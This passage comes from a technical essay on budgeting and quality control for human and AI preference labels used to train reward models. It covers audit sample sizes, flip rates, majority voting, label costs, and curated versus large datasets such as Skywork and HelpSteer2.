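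Language models differ from these robots in ways that should help. Their reward models start from pretrained networks rather than from scratch, and developers usually limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, although a similar penalty made performance worse when Tien and colleagues tried it in the robot tasks. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments with language models, more comparisons kept helping, though slowly. The robot results are therefore weak evidence that extra noisy labels make a language reward model worse, but stronger evidence that high accuracy on held-out pairs can hide a serious error, because that problem doesn't depend on network size.

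### Auditing the labels

The most direct check is to have experts relabel a random sample of the dataset. The developer should group the pairs by features that labelers might mistake for quality, such as length, formatting and agreement with the user's opinion, and draw a random sample from each group. The experts shouldn't see the original labels, and they should see the responses in random order. Sampling only the labels that an automatic tool has flagged would miss many errors that labelers share.

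Experts should also mark the pairs that are too close to call. Disagreement on these pairs may reflect ordinary variation, so the error rate should include only the clear pairs.

Suppose the developer wants to know whether the error rate for one type of pair is 10% or 20%. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, covers this kind of test for the share of defective items, using a normal approximation. With $p_0 = 0.1$ and $p_1 = 0.2$, the number of clear pairs needed is

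$$n = \left(\frac{z_1\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_2\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

With a 5% risk of a false alarm ($z_1 = 1.96$), an 80% chance of detecting the higher rate ($z_2 = 0.84$) requires 86 pairs, and a 90% chance requires 122. A simple rule is to relabel 100 clear pairs of each type and treat 15 or more errors within a type as a sign of the higher rate. This rule gives the wrong answer about 7% of the time when the true rate is 10%, and 8% of the time when it is 20% (own calculations).

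Several things can raise the number:

- **Expert mistakes.** If the experts are wrong on 5% of pairs at random, true rates of 10% and 20% look like 14% and 23%, and the 86 pairs become 133. Two experts discussing each pair can reduce such mistakes, as the summarization researchers' discussions suggested.
- **Many types of pair.** With eight types, the chance of at least one false alarm is about a third. Bringing it back to 5% takes 134 pairs per type.
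- **Comparing two types with each other.** Telling a type with 10% errors from one with 20%, when neither rate is known beforehand, takes about 200 pairs of each (own calculations).

Auditing 100 clear pairs of each of four types costs 1,600 dollars at four dollars per expert label, plus the cost of the close pairs that the experts set aside. If a rare type makes up a larger share of the audit than of the dataset, the developer should weight each type's error rate by its share of the dataset when calculating the overall error rate.

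Labelers can share a bias that the overall error rate doesn't reveal, so the next step is to check which way the mistakes go. Suppose experts prefer the longer response in 100 clear pairs and the shorter one in another 100. If the original labels are wrong on 5 of the first group and 25 of the second, the average error rate is 15%, but the labelers clearly favor length. Random flips would produce similar error rates in both groups. If there are no random flips and the two groups have similar reward gaps, the bias is half the difference between the log-odds of an error in each group, or about 0.9 (own calculation).

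The most urgent problem to find is a type of pair where more than half the labels are wrong, because more labels would then make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer. A small sample will usually reveal a severe case. If labelers are wrong on 80% of some type, a sample of 20 will contain at least 15 errors about 80% of the time. If they are wrong half the time, that happens only 2% of the time (own calculation).

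Small biases are much harder to detect. To test for one suspected bias, the developer can use pairs with a known answer instead of asking experts. For length bias, they can pad a copy of a response with repetition until it is longer by a typical amount, then ask the crowd to compare the two. The padded copy is no better, so if the crowd chooses it more than half the time, that suggests length bias. With 25% flips, a bias of 0.11 would lead the crowd to choose the padded copy only 51.3% of the time, and distinguishing that from 50% would take about 10,800 labels. At $v = 10{,}000$, where the break-even bias is 1.1, about 130 labels would be enough (own calculations).

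## Choosing who labels and how often

If labelers make only random errors, the developer should buy from whoever supplies the most clean-label equivalents per dollar. A label with flip rate $\varepsilon$ is worth $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ of a clean one on evenly matched pairs, so the number to compare is

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}{c+g}$$

where $c$ is the price of the label and $g$ is the cost of the pair itself, meaning the prompt and the two responses. An expert with 10% errors supplies 0.64 of a clean label, and a crowd worker with 25% errors supplies 0.25. If pairs are free, the expert is therefore worth up to 2.56 times the crowd worker's price. When crowd labels cost one dollar, an expert at two dollars is a good purchase and an expert at four dollars isn't.

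The cost of each pair strengthens the case for hiring the expert, because the developer pays that cost whoever labels the pair. If each pair costs one dollar, it is worth paying the same expert up to 4.12 dollars (own calculation).

### Comparing two labelers without knowing their error rates

The rule needs flip rates, which are hard to measure on close pairs. But comparing two labelers requires only the ratio of their values. Have both of them label the same pairs, and have a third person label those pairs as a reference. If the first labeler agrees with the reference on a share $A_1$ of the pairs and the second on a share $A_2$, then one label from the first is worth

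$$\left(\frac{2A_1-1}{2A_2-1}\right)^2$$

labels from the second (own calculation). Random errors in the reference labels shrink $2A_1-1$ and $2A_2-1$ by the same factor, and so does ordinary Bradley–Terry variation on close pairs, so both cancel.

For example, if an expert agrees with the reference 77% of the time and a crowd worker 68% of the time, one expert label is worth 2.25 crowd labels. But with 400 pairs, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 4.1. Quadrupling the sample narrows that range to between 1.7 and 3.0 (own calculation). A labeler who shares the reference's bias will also look more accurate than they are.

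### Paying for several votes

Suppose each pair has one correct answer, and labelers make independent errors 25% of the time. A majority of three is wrong when at least two of them err, which has probability

$$3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon^3 = 0.156$$

The majority label is worth $(1-2\times0.156)^2 = 0.47$ of a clean one. It costs as much as three single labels on different pairs, which together would have been worth 0.75.

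Voting can still win if pairs are expensive, because it needs fewer of them. With the price of a label as the unit, the two plans are equally good when

$$\frac{0.47}{3+g} = \frac{0.25}{1+g}$$

which gives $g = 1.25$. Single labels are the better purchase unless a new pair costs more than about 1.25 labels. The table repeats the calculation for other flip rates (own calculation).

| Flip rate | Value of one label | Value of a majority of three | Pair cost above which voting wins, in labels |
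|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.89 | 4.1 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.63 | 1.7 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.47 | 1.25 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

The last column never falls below 0.6, however bad the labelers are. A pair of sampled responses to an existing prompt usually costs far less than that. Pairs can cost more than the labels when specialists write the prompts or when each response takes a long time to compute.

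Buying votes one at a time is cheaper. At a 25% flip rate, the first vote on a pair is worth 0.25 and the second adds 0.15. If the first two votes disagree, they cancel out, and a third adds 0.25, as much as the first vote on a new pair but without the cost of that pair. If they agree, a third vote adds only 0.04. Stopping after two matching votes gives the same majority label as always buying three, but takes 2.4 votes on average and lowers the break-even pair cost from 1.25 labels to 0.54 (own calculation).

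All of this depends on independent errors, since voting doesn't remove a bias that labelers share.

### What a majority label leaves out

With three votes at a 25% flip rate, a unanimous label is wrong 3.6% of the time, while a 2–1 majority is wrong 25% of the time, the same as a single label. Recording only the winner hides this difference. If training gives the unanimous pairs more weight, three votes are worth up to 0.52 of a clean label instead of 0.47, and the break-even pair cost falls from 1.25 labels to 0.87. Entering the three votes as separate labels is simpler and makes them worth 0.50 of a clean label (own calculations).

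Majority voting loses more information when a pair has no single correct answer. On an evenly matched pair under the Bradley–Terry model, three separate votes carry three times as much information about the reward gap as one vote, but their majority keeps only three-quarters of that information. A majority also exaggerates the gap. If labelers prefer one response 73% of the time, which is a gap of 1, a majority of three prefers it 82% of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of 1.5. A gap of 4 becomes 6.9 (own calculations). Combining majority labels and single labels in one dataset therefore mixes two reward scales.

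In this setting, repeated votes are also less wasteful than the 0.47 figure suggests. If the reward model's features fully explain the gaps, three separate votes on one pair are worth about as much as single votes on three pairs, as long as there are still many more pairs than features. The main reason to buy new pairs would then be to cover more prompts. Real preference data probably falls between the two cases, with labeling mistakes on clear pairs and real variation in judgment on close ones.

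When annotators disagree, developers usually use the majority label. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of why annotators disagree, describes this as standard practice and also tests training reward models on every annotator's label separately.

AI judges can report a probability for each answer, and developers often discard it in the same way. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, had three language models classify news sentences, online comments and protest reports, and used the results in regressions alongside a few hundred human labels. With a simple correction based on the human labels, using probabilities instead of hard labels reduced the regression error in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 3.4% to 20.8%. That is equivalent to having 7% to 59% more human labels, if error falls with the square root of their number (own calculation). Without human labels to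 correct them, the probabilities did better than hard labels in only five of the nine combinations.

### Experiments that spread or concentrate labels

Several teams have compared these plans on tasks other than preference labeling. In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) allowed each plan 12,000 annotations, drawn from the several human labels each example already had. One plan used a single label for each of 12,000 examples, and another used the majority of three labels for each of 4,000 examples. A cleaning plan started with a single label for each of 10,000 examples, trained a model on them, and added two more labels for each of the 1,000 examples where the model's loss was largest. The table gives the average score across models, and its last column gives the score when all 12,000 examples have their best available label.

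| Task | 12,000 × 1 | 4,000 × 3 | Cleaning | 12,000 best labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Inference between sentences | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Question answering | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 | 30.1 |

The three-vote plan scored lowest for every model on every task. Correcting all 12,000 labels would have added only 0.5 to 1.5 points, so voting could not have helped much, and cutting the number of examples to a third lowered scores by more than that. The cleaning plan's lead over single labels is less certain, because it is 0.1 to 0.7 points and scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.5 on the first two tasks, 1.5 on sentiment and 4.5 on question answering.

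*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) proves that with a large enough budget, one label per example is best when workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. The threshold comes from an upper bound on the error, and in the paper's experiments single labels also gave better results with much less accurate workers. The paper's algorithm trains a model on the raw labels, estimates each worker's reliability by comparing their labels with the model's predictions, and retrains the model, giving more weight to labels from reliable workers.

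They tested it on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with simulated workers, about a fifth of whom were always right while the rest guessed. For a fixed total number of labels, collecting one per image gave the lowest error. The same was true for two other image collections, ImageNet with 1.2 million simulated labels and MS-COCO with 35,000 real ones. A standard method that judges workers only by their disagreements with each other did better with five labels per image than with one, because with single labels there are no disagreements to measure.

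This is a good reason to record who supplied each preference label. If a fifth of labelers are always right and the others guess at random, telling them apart makes the labels worth five times as much (own calculation). With preferences, though, careful labelers who have unusual taste or whose colleagues all share a bias can look like they are guessing.

Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, studied conversations in which three annotators had labeled the emotion in each utterance. They compared spreading votes evenly across utterances with putting three votes on some and none on the rest. Spreading did better at all five budgets on all three datasets, and the difference was statistically significant in 14 of the 15 cases. But they measured how well the votes predicted the annotators' labels for the next utterance, so under the concentrated plan many predictions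 had no votes to draw on. A reward model can be trained on only the pairs that have labels, so this result is weak evidence about reward models. A more relevant measure is how much each vote helped to predict another annotator's label for the same utterance. By that measure, the second vote helped 32% to 38% as much as the first (own calculation).

Other results favor repeated labels when noise is high. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, compared poker hands and classified handwritten digits with controlled amounts of noise, and found that resampling old labels became more important relative to new examples as noise increased. *ActiveLab* (2023), which presents a method for choosing which examples to label or relabel, concluded that relabeling appears vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong. Its test started with 500 labeled examples and added 100 labels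 at a time from a pool of 1,500 more.

According to the formula, single labels are better at every flip rate when new examples are free, so wrong labels must have done more harm in these experiments than the formula predicts. That can happen when a model memorizes them. A developer can check for this extra harm with the flip experiment described earlier. At 25% flips, if the measured multiplier is $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^k$ with $k = 2.7$ instead of 2, the break-even pair cost falls from 1.25 labels to 0.47, and once $k$ exceeds about 3.5, three votes are better even when pairs are free (own calculation).

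None of these five studies used preference data. The closest check comes from Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons, where single labelers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time and a majority of three agreed 77% of the time. By the agreement formula, a majority label was worth $(0.54/0.44)^2 = 1.5$ single labels but cost as much as three. Voting would therefore save money only if obtaining a new pair cost at least as much as about three labels (own calculation), so their decision to collect one label per comparison looks right.

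### Relabeling only the doubtful pairs

A developer can buy extra labels only for examples whose first label is probably wrong, instead of having annotators vote on every example. Chen and colleagues chose which labels to recheck by looking for large loss, and in the sentiment task, 57% of the labels they chose differed from the best available label. When they picked examples for relabeling at random instead, scores fell on all four tasks, by 0.5 to 1.6 points. They had reserved a sixth of the budget for relabeling, but a later test suggested that a third would have been better.

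For preference pairs, the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses helps separate wrong labels from reasonable labels on close pairs. If 10% of labels are flipped, a label that contradicts a true reward gap of 4 is a flip 86% of the time, compared with 23% for a gap of 1 (own calculation). The relabeling budget should therefore go first to labels that contradict a large predicted gap. The random audit is still necessary to catch errors that labelers share.

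A different person should do the relabeling, because a person's biases tend to persist. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) argues that asking one expert repeatedly is equivalent to asking several, but it assumes that errors are independent.

### Choosing pairs that teach more

Choosing pairs that make each label twice as informative has the same effect as halving the total cost of labels and pairs. When 25% of labels are flipped, a label on an evenly matched pair carries 4.8 times as much information as a label on a pair with a reward gap of 2, provided that the responses in both pairs differ equally in their features (own calculation).

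*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024), a study of limited annotation budgets, found that choosing pairs with small predicted reward gaps and spending more of the budget in early rounds of training both produced better models. The study used a model in place of human labelers and assumed that every pair cost the same to label. Real labelers may need longer for close pairs, and they also disagree more on them. Sun and colleagues calculate that, under their model, a labeler of fixed reliability picks the better response 73% of the time when the variance of the rewards is 2, and 84% when it is 10. They suggest comparing responses to different prompts, which widens the gaps. But this makes labels more accurate partly because the comparisons are easier, so the gain in accuracy overstates the gain in information.

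The earlier result with middle-ranked responses, which often failed to improve the gold reward, suggests that closeness in reward alone is a poor basis for choosing pairs. Two nearly identical responses are close in reward, but a label comparing them gives the reward model little information. The best pairs to label are those where the responses are clearly different and the reward model's prediction is uncertain.

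Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated comparisons among 100 items with known values. Their method works like a Swiss chess tournament, using each round's results to choose pairs with uncertain outcomes for the next. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and random pairing needed more than 17,500 to outperform it. A sevenfold saving is unlikely with language models, because the simulation estimated a separate score for each of the 100 items, while a reward model has to score responses that were not in its training data. Labelers may also have to wait between rounds while the developer computes the next pairs.

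### What labels cost

Published prices for human labels differ mostly because the tasks take different amounts of time. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports paying people on the crowdsourcing site Prolific 8.3 cents per label to identify hate speech in TikTok comments. At the study's rate of £9 an hour, about 12 dollars, that pays for 25 seconds of work. Preference pairs usually take longer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on reward models, estimates that each pair takes between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and costs 10 to 70 cents. Five minutes at the Prolific rate would cost one dollar (own calculation).

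*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates a cost of $1.30 per human-labeled pair, based on what an earlier project spent on crowd workers in 2022. Specialists' time can cost many times as much.

AI labels are far cheaper than human labels. A GPT-5.2 label for a TikTok comment cost a tenth of a cent. Banerjee and colleagues paid about 1 cent per helpfulness pair and 2 cents per summary pair, including generating the responses and 32 votes from an AI judge.

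An AI label costs 1 cent and a human label costs 1.30 dollars, so random errors in the AI labels can hardly ever justify buying human ones. Even if the human labels were perfect, the AI judge would be the better purchase unless its random flip rate exceeded about 45% (own calculation). The case for human labels therefore depends on the AI judge making systematic errors.

The results from Banerjee and colleagues fit this. They spent equal amounts on human and AI data, then trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each, using DPO after ordinary fine-tuning. For $1,000, they got 769 human pairs or about 98,000 AI pairs. Up to that budget, the AI data did at least as well as every human source, but most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, after which results leveled off or declined. On helpfulness, $13,000 worth of human data beat the AI data for two of the three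 models, but on summaries human data never did. The datasets differed in their prompts and responses as well as their labels, and another AI judge scored the results.

The 32 votes per pair were probably not the best use of that money. Generating a helpfulness pair cost half as much as one vote, which is below the break-even point for buying repeated votes. A single vote matched the majority 92% of the time, so if the mismatches were random, one vote per pair would have kept 70% of the value for 1/22 of the price (own calculation).

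### One budget, three plans

In this invented example, a developer has $10,000. Crowd labels cost $1 each and are flipped 25% of the time, while expert labels cost $4 each and are flipped 10% of the time. The audit from the previous section costs $1,600, leaving $8,400 for training labels. The developer can buy one crowd label per pair, up to three crowd votes per pair (stopping if the first two agree), or one expert label per pair.

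The table shows each plan twice, once with sampled responses to existing prompts, which cost almost nothing per pair, and once with specially written prompts, which cost two dollars per pair (own calculation).

| Plan | Free pairs: number | Free pairs: clean-label equivalent | Two-dollar pairs: number | Two-dollar pairs: clean-label equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, one label | 8,400 | 2,100 | 2,800 | 700 |
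| Crowd, up to three votes | 3,537 | 1,672 | 1,920 | 908 |
| Expert, one label | 2,100 | 1,344 | 1,400 | 896 |

Single crowd labels are clearly the best plan when pairs are free. When pairs cost two dollars each, they come last, and the other two plans are practically tied. Always paying for three votes would have been worse, at 1,323 with free pairs and 794 with two-dollar pairs.

The choice of who labels and how often has a modest effect on accuracy. If accuracy rises 1.1 points with each doubling of the data, as measured for summaries, choosing single crowd labels over experts gains 0.7 points when pairs are free, and choosing votes over single labels gains 0.4 points when pairs cost two dollars each. The choice also affects how long labeling takes. Skywork's team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, so a similar team would need three to four weeks for 8,400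 labels.

If pairs were free, an AI judge that flips 25% of labels at random and costs 1 cent per label would supply about 100 times as many clean-label equivalents as the crowd. If each pair cost two dollars, the judge would supply only about 1,045, little more than the voting plan, because nearly all the money would go to the prompts.

A bias that crowd workers share but experts don't could change the ranking. In the small model with $v = 100$ from the previous section, a length bias of 0.16 among crowd workers would erase their lead on free pairs. With that bias, they would choose the longer of two equally good responses 54% of the time, before any random flips (own calculation). To detect a bias that small, the developer would need the padded-copy test.

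## Choosing between a small curated dataset, a large noisy one and a mixture

Tens of millions of preference pairs are free to download, so a developer can spend the budget on deciding which of them to keep and which labels to correct, rather than start by buying new labels. Several teams have trained better reward models on a small selection of their data than on all the data they had collected, and they often describe this as quality beating quantity. But selection usually changes the prompts, responses and topics as well as the labels, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from having fewer wrong labels.

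### Skywork's 80,000 pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, began with 378,000 pairs from seven public datasets and kept about 80,000. Some 93% of the pool came from Magpie, a series of four synthetic datasets. Language models had written its prompts and responses, and an existing reward model, ArmoRM, had picked the winners. The team selected from Magpie in three steps:

1. They averaged ArmoRM's scores for the two responses in each pair.
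2. They subtracted 0.05 or 0.1 from the pairs that weaker models had written, because ArmoRM seemed to overrate them.
3. They kept the top 30% of the mathematics and coding pairs and the top 10% of everything else.

They kept a pair from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, only if its prompt was adversarial and an earlier version of their reward model already ranked the pair correctly. Training on all the adversarial pairs had reduced general accuracy more than it improved safety.

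None of these steps checked whether a label was right. The table gives the resulting RewardBench scores for two base models, along with those for Preference 700K, a popular mixture of eight datasets.

| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| Skywork's full pool, 378,000 | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| Skywork's selection, 80,000 | 92.5 | 93.8 |

The selection beat Preference 700K, a set almost nine times its size, by more than 5 points, and most of that lead came from switching to the Skywork pool, before any filtering. For the smaller model, the unfiltered pool added 4.9 points over Preference 700K, and selecting from it added only 0.7. That 0.7 could be chance, because RewardBench has 2,985 test pairs, which gives a score of 92% a standard error of at least half a point (own calculation). For the larger model, the selection added 1.2 points.

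About nine-tenths of the lead over Preference 700K in average score (own calculation) came from Chat Hard, one of RewardBench's four categories. Chat Hard contains adversarial pairs, and the smaller model's score on it rose from 67.3 to 87.3. Skywork's pool includes OffsetBias, a dataset of about 8,500 pairs in which the rejected response reads well but contains a specific error. Training on those pairs helps a model on Chat Hard, whatever the error rate in the rest of the data.

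The smaller dataset's lead disappears on other tests. The later *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports scores on RewardBench and six newer benchmarks. A model trained on Preference 700K scored 85.6 on RewardBench, and the 8-billion-parameter model trained on a corrected version of the 80,000 pairs scored 93.1. The model trained on the larger dataset had a slightly higher average on the other six benchmarks, at 65.9 against 65.1 (own calculation). The two models may not have had the same base, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that the smaller dataset was better in general.

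RewardBench's maintainers had found that about 5,000 of the dataset's prompts overlapped with prompts in the benchmark. A Llama model had generated the overlapping prompts, and the maintainers suspected that it had seen the benchmark's prompts during training. Liu and colleagues removed those pairs, released the remaining 77,000 as version 0.2, and retrained. Removing leaked test questions would normally lower scores, but they rose slightly, to 93.1 and 94.3. Preference 700K contained more overlapping prompts, about 15,300, so contamination probably doesn't explain why training on it produced lower scores.

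Across all seven benchmarks, however, the correction, which removed about 6% of the pairs, lowered the smaller model's average from 70.1 to 69.1 and raised the larger one's from 70.5 to 71.2. A gap of a point or less between two datasets is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

After the release, the team filtered the set further, using manual inspection and several language models. Training on the remaining 66,000 pairs raised the RewardBench scores to 94.9 and 96.3. Adding back 20,000 carefully chosen Magpie pairs raised them to 95.5 and 96.8. The team didn't release these models, partly because they couldn't tell whether the scores reflected better rewards or overfitting to the benchmark.

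### HelpSteer2 and the choice of test

HelpSteer2, one of the seven datasets in Skywork's pool, is smaller and more carefully collected, with about 10,000 pairs. Human annotators rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the response rated more helpful counts as preferred. The dataset contributed to Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which scored 92.2 on RewardBench and was the strongest reward model there before Skywork's.

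That model had 340 billion parameters, though. When the second Skywork team trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 alone, using a recipe meant for models of at most 8 billion parameters, it scored 83.7 on RewardBench. The same team gave dozens of public datasets this treatment, which makes it possible to compare HelpSteer2 with larger collections:

| Dataset | Average of seven benchmarks | Arena votes only |
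|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 10,000 pairs | 63.6 | 61.5 |
| Arena votes, 55,000 pairs | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| Arena votes, 100,000 pairs | 61.7 | 69.4 |
| Preference 700K | 68.7 | 63.6 |
| All datasets combined | 68.9 | 65.5 |

On average, HelpSteer2 did better than ten times as many votes from Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots' answers, but much worse than Preference 700K. The last column shows results on the one benchmark made up of Arena votes. There, the order of the first three rows reverses, and the 100,000 Arena votes beat every other dataset the team tried. The choice of benchmark can therefore decide whether the small careful set or the large crowdsourced one looks better. Similarly, 10,000 safety pairs beat 140,000 general ones in Shen and colleagues' experiment.

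Combining all the datasets gave 68.9, while the best single one gave 69.4. Simply accumulating pairs was no better than picking a good source.

### Keeping the pairs a model finds easy

In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) selected pairs from a single dataset, which keeps the source of the prompts and responses constant. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF for several passes and recorded each pair's loss. They called pairs robust if the loss was consistently low, non-robust if the loss was high and accuracy was low, and ambiguous if the loss fluctuated. They then trained reward models on half-size subsets of each kind, used them to optimize policies, and had GPT-4 judge the policies' responses against reference answers. The table shows wins plus half of the ties (own calculation).

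| Training pairs | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Robust half | 59.6% | 73.3% |
| Full dataset | 53.5% | 59.8% |
| Non-robust half | 45.2% | 57.0% |
| Ambiguous half | 39.0% | 52.7% |

The robust half clearly beat the full dataset. But a low loss shows only that the model easily learned to agree with the label. On an evenly matched pair, even a label given in good faith has a loss of about 0.69 however long training continues, unless the model memorizes it. Selecting for low loss therefore removes close pairs along with wrong labels. Removing close pairs may help on its own, as Sun and colleagues' results with wide-gap pairs suggest.

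The bottom two rows are also evidence against label error as the main cause. Training on the ambiguous pairs, many of which people find hard to tell apart, produced a worse policy than training on the non-robust pairs. If most of the non-robust labels were wrong, training on them should have produced the worst policy.

Zhang and colleagues turned the idea into a training method called Collaborative Reward Modeling, which trains two reward models together. In each batch, each model selects the low-loss pairs used to train the other, so that neither reinforces its own mistakes. The method also presents pairs in order from easy to hard. With no added label flips, it raised the RewardBench score of a model trained on HH-RLHF from 66.5 to 77.6. A version that kept the ordering but discarded no pairs scored 73.7, achieving about two-thirds of the gain. A model that filtered pairs by its own loss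 scored 71.2.

### Curating 40 million pairs

The second Skywork project tried to get both quality and quantity by automating the selection. Its team collected 40 million public preference pairs from more than 40 sources and processed them in two stages. Over 99% of the pairs had prompts or responses written by language models.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. Language models described each pair, noting the type of task, how objective or controversial it was, and what a good answer should contain. Human annotators corrected these descriptions for a small set and then labeled it, checking facts with a search engine and code by having a language model run it. These were the gold labels. In every round, the team did the following:

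1. They trained a reward model on the labels from AI judges and tested it on the gold labels.
2. For each gold pair, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool, taking the most where the reward model had been wrong.
3. They had several AI judges label the retrieved pairs, with similar gold examples in the prompt as a guide.

The second stage handled the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human labeling. The team trained another reward model, the gold model, only on human-verified pairs. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the best model from the first stage or the AI judges.

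About 26 million pairs remained. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on them averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. The team then added pairs from the 14 million rejected ones with their labels reversed, and the average rose to 88.6.

People who checked a sample agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed. If those rates held for the whole pool, about 40% of the original labels were wrong, and reversing those the filter rejected would reduce the error rate to 12% (own calculation). The 40% estimate seems high, and it counts honest disagreement on close pairs as error, but it would explain why adding 12 million uncurated pairs in an early version of the project produced a reward model no better than the one trained on the starting set.

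With curation, adding pairs kept helping. In a training run on 16 million curated pairs, the model outscored the earlier 70-billion-parameter model after seeing only 1.8% of them, about 290,000. Its score kept rising with the rest of the data, and the project's biggest gains came in the second stage, which added the most pairs, although the team describes the early result as quality beating volume.

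Human effort improved the score more than its share of the data would suggest. In tests on the first round, filtering by AI judges alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. The team also compared three levels of care on similar subsets of pairs. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. They raised it by 1.1 when they also had the written descriptions and guidelines, and by 3.2 when they had search engines and other tools as well. The subsets differed by up to 0.6 points before relabeling, so only the 3.2-point gain is clearly more than chance. The full procedure took longer per pair, and the comparison doesn't account for how else annotators could have used that time.

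Over about nine months, the annotators produced roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels (own calculation), well under 1% of the final dataset.

### The same pairs with better labels

To isolate the effect of label errors, a developer would train on the same pairs twice:

1. Draw a random sample from the pool and have careful labelers judge it again without seeing the original labels.
2. Remove the pairs they can't decide from both versions, so that the two stay the same size.
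3. Train one reward model on the original labels and one on the new labels, with the same base model and number of updates.
4. Test both on carefully labeled pairs from another source.

Training a third model only on the pairs where the two labels agree would show how discarding the wrong labels compares with correcting them.

Chen and colleagues' study of labeling budgets makes this comparison outside preference labeling, and found that better labels helped only a little. An experiment in *Skywork-Reward-V2* comes close to the same comparison for preference pairs. It tracks the pool of pairs through the eight rounds of the first stage and trains a model on several versions of the pool.

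| Version of the pool | Starting set | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Pairs that failed the check removed | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Failed pairs put back with labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |
| Reversed as above, but checked without human guidance | 70.5 | 74.5 |

By the last round, the corrected version was 10.8 points ahead of the original. Different prompts or response sources can't explain a gap that large, because nearly all the pairs are the same. The corrected version is slightly smaller because annotators dropped pairs they couldn't decide. Removing these pairs, the most ambiguous ones, may have helped on its own.

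Random label flips don't explain the gap either. They should lower a learning curve without changing its slope, but as the dataset grew from 80,000 pairs to about a million, training on the original labels gained about 0.6 points per doubling and training on the corrected ones gained about 2.7 (own calculation). A curve that flattens this early suggests systematic errors, which more labels can't remove.

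The new labels may instead have matched the benchmarks better. The annotators worked from written criteria, and the benchmarks also favor pairs with a clear right answer. Results from training policies make this less likely to be the full explanation. When the team optimized Llama-3.1-8B, its average on four chat benchmarks fell from 33.2 to 31.6 with the first Skywork reward model of the same size and rose from 33.2 to 40.9 with the new one. The new reward model also had far more data, so this comparison supports the whole procedure rather than the better labels alone.

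These experiments support the claim that correcting labels can help a great deal when the errors are systematic, and that adding more pairs becomes useful again after the correction. They don't establish that quality beats quantity in general. The 80,000-pair selection and the robust half of HH-RLHF are weaker evidence about labels, because both also changed the kinds of pairs the model was trained on.

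### When to discard and when to weight

Suppose a developer has found a group of labels that are worse than the rest. If the errors are random flips on evenly matched pairs, $n$ labels with an average flip rate of $\varepsilon$ are worth $n(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ clean ones. Removing a small group with flip rate $e$ makes $n$ smaller but lowers the average flip rate. Working out the change gives a simple rule, which is that discarding the group helps only if

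$$e > \frac{1}{4} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

If 10% of the labels in a dataset are flipped, removing a group of labels helps only when more than 30% of that group is flipped (own calculation).

Filtering can easily meet that standard when flips are common. Zhang and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a dataset. Of the 40% of pairs with the highest loss under an ordinary reward model, 78% had flipped labels. Discarding all of those high-loss pairs would leave a flip rate of about 15%. If the remaining flips were random, the clean-label equivalent of 100,000 original labels would rise from 4,000 to about 30,000 (own calculation). In a dataset with few flips, most high-loss labels are unflipped labels on close pairs, and the same filter would do more harm than good.

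The developer can also keep every label and give the worse ones less weight in the loss. For random flips, the best weight is proportional to $1-2e$, which stays above zero until a label is no better than a coin toss. Take 5,000 careful labels with 5% flips and 50,000 cheap ones with 40% (own calculation):

| Training labels | Clean-label equivalent |
|---|---|
| Careful labels only | 4,050 |
| Cheap labels only | 2,000 |
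| Both, with equal weight | 3,820 |
| Both, with careful labels counting 4.5 times as much | 6,050 |

Pooling the two sets without weighting them is slightly worse than using the careful labels alone. With the right weights, the value of the mixture is the sum of the two sets' values. If the cheap labels share a bias, they should get a lower weight than this formula gives.

### Learning the weights from a trusted set

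Flip rates and biases are hard to know in advance, so Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learn the weights from the model's loss on a small set of trusted pairs, which they call the target. Every training label starts with a weight of one. After a stretch of training, the algorithm calculates how the loss on the target would have changed if each label had counted slightly more. It then raises the weights of labels for which the loss would have fallen, lowers the others, and repeats.

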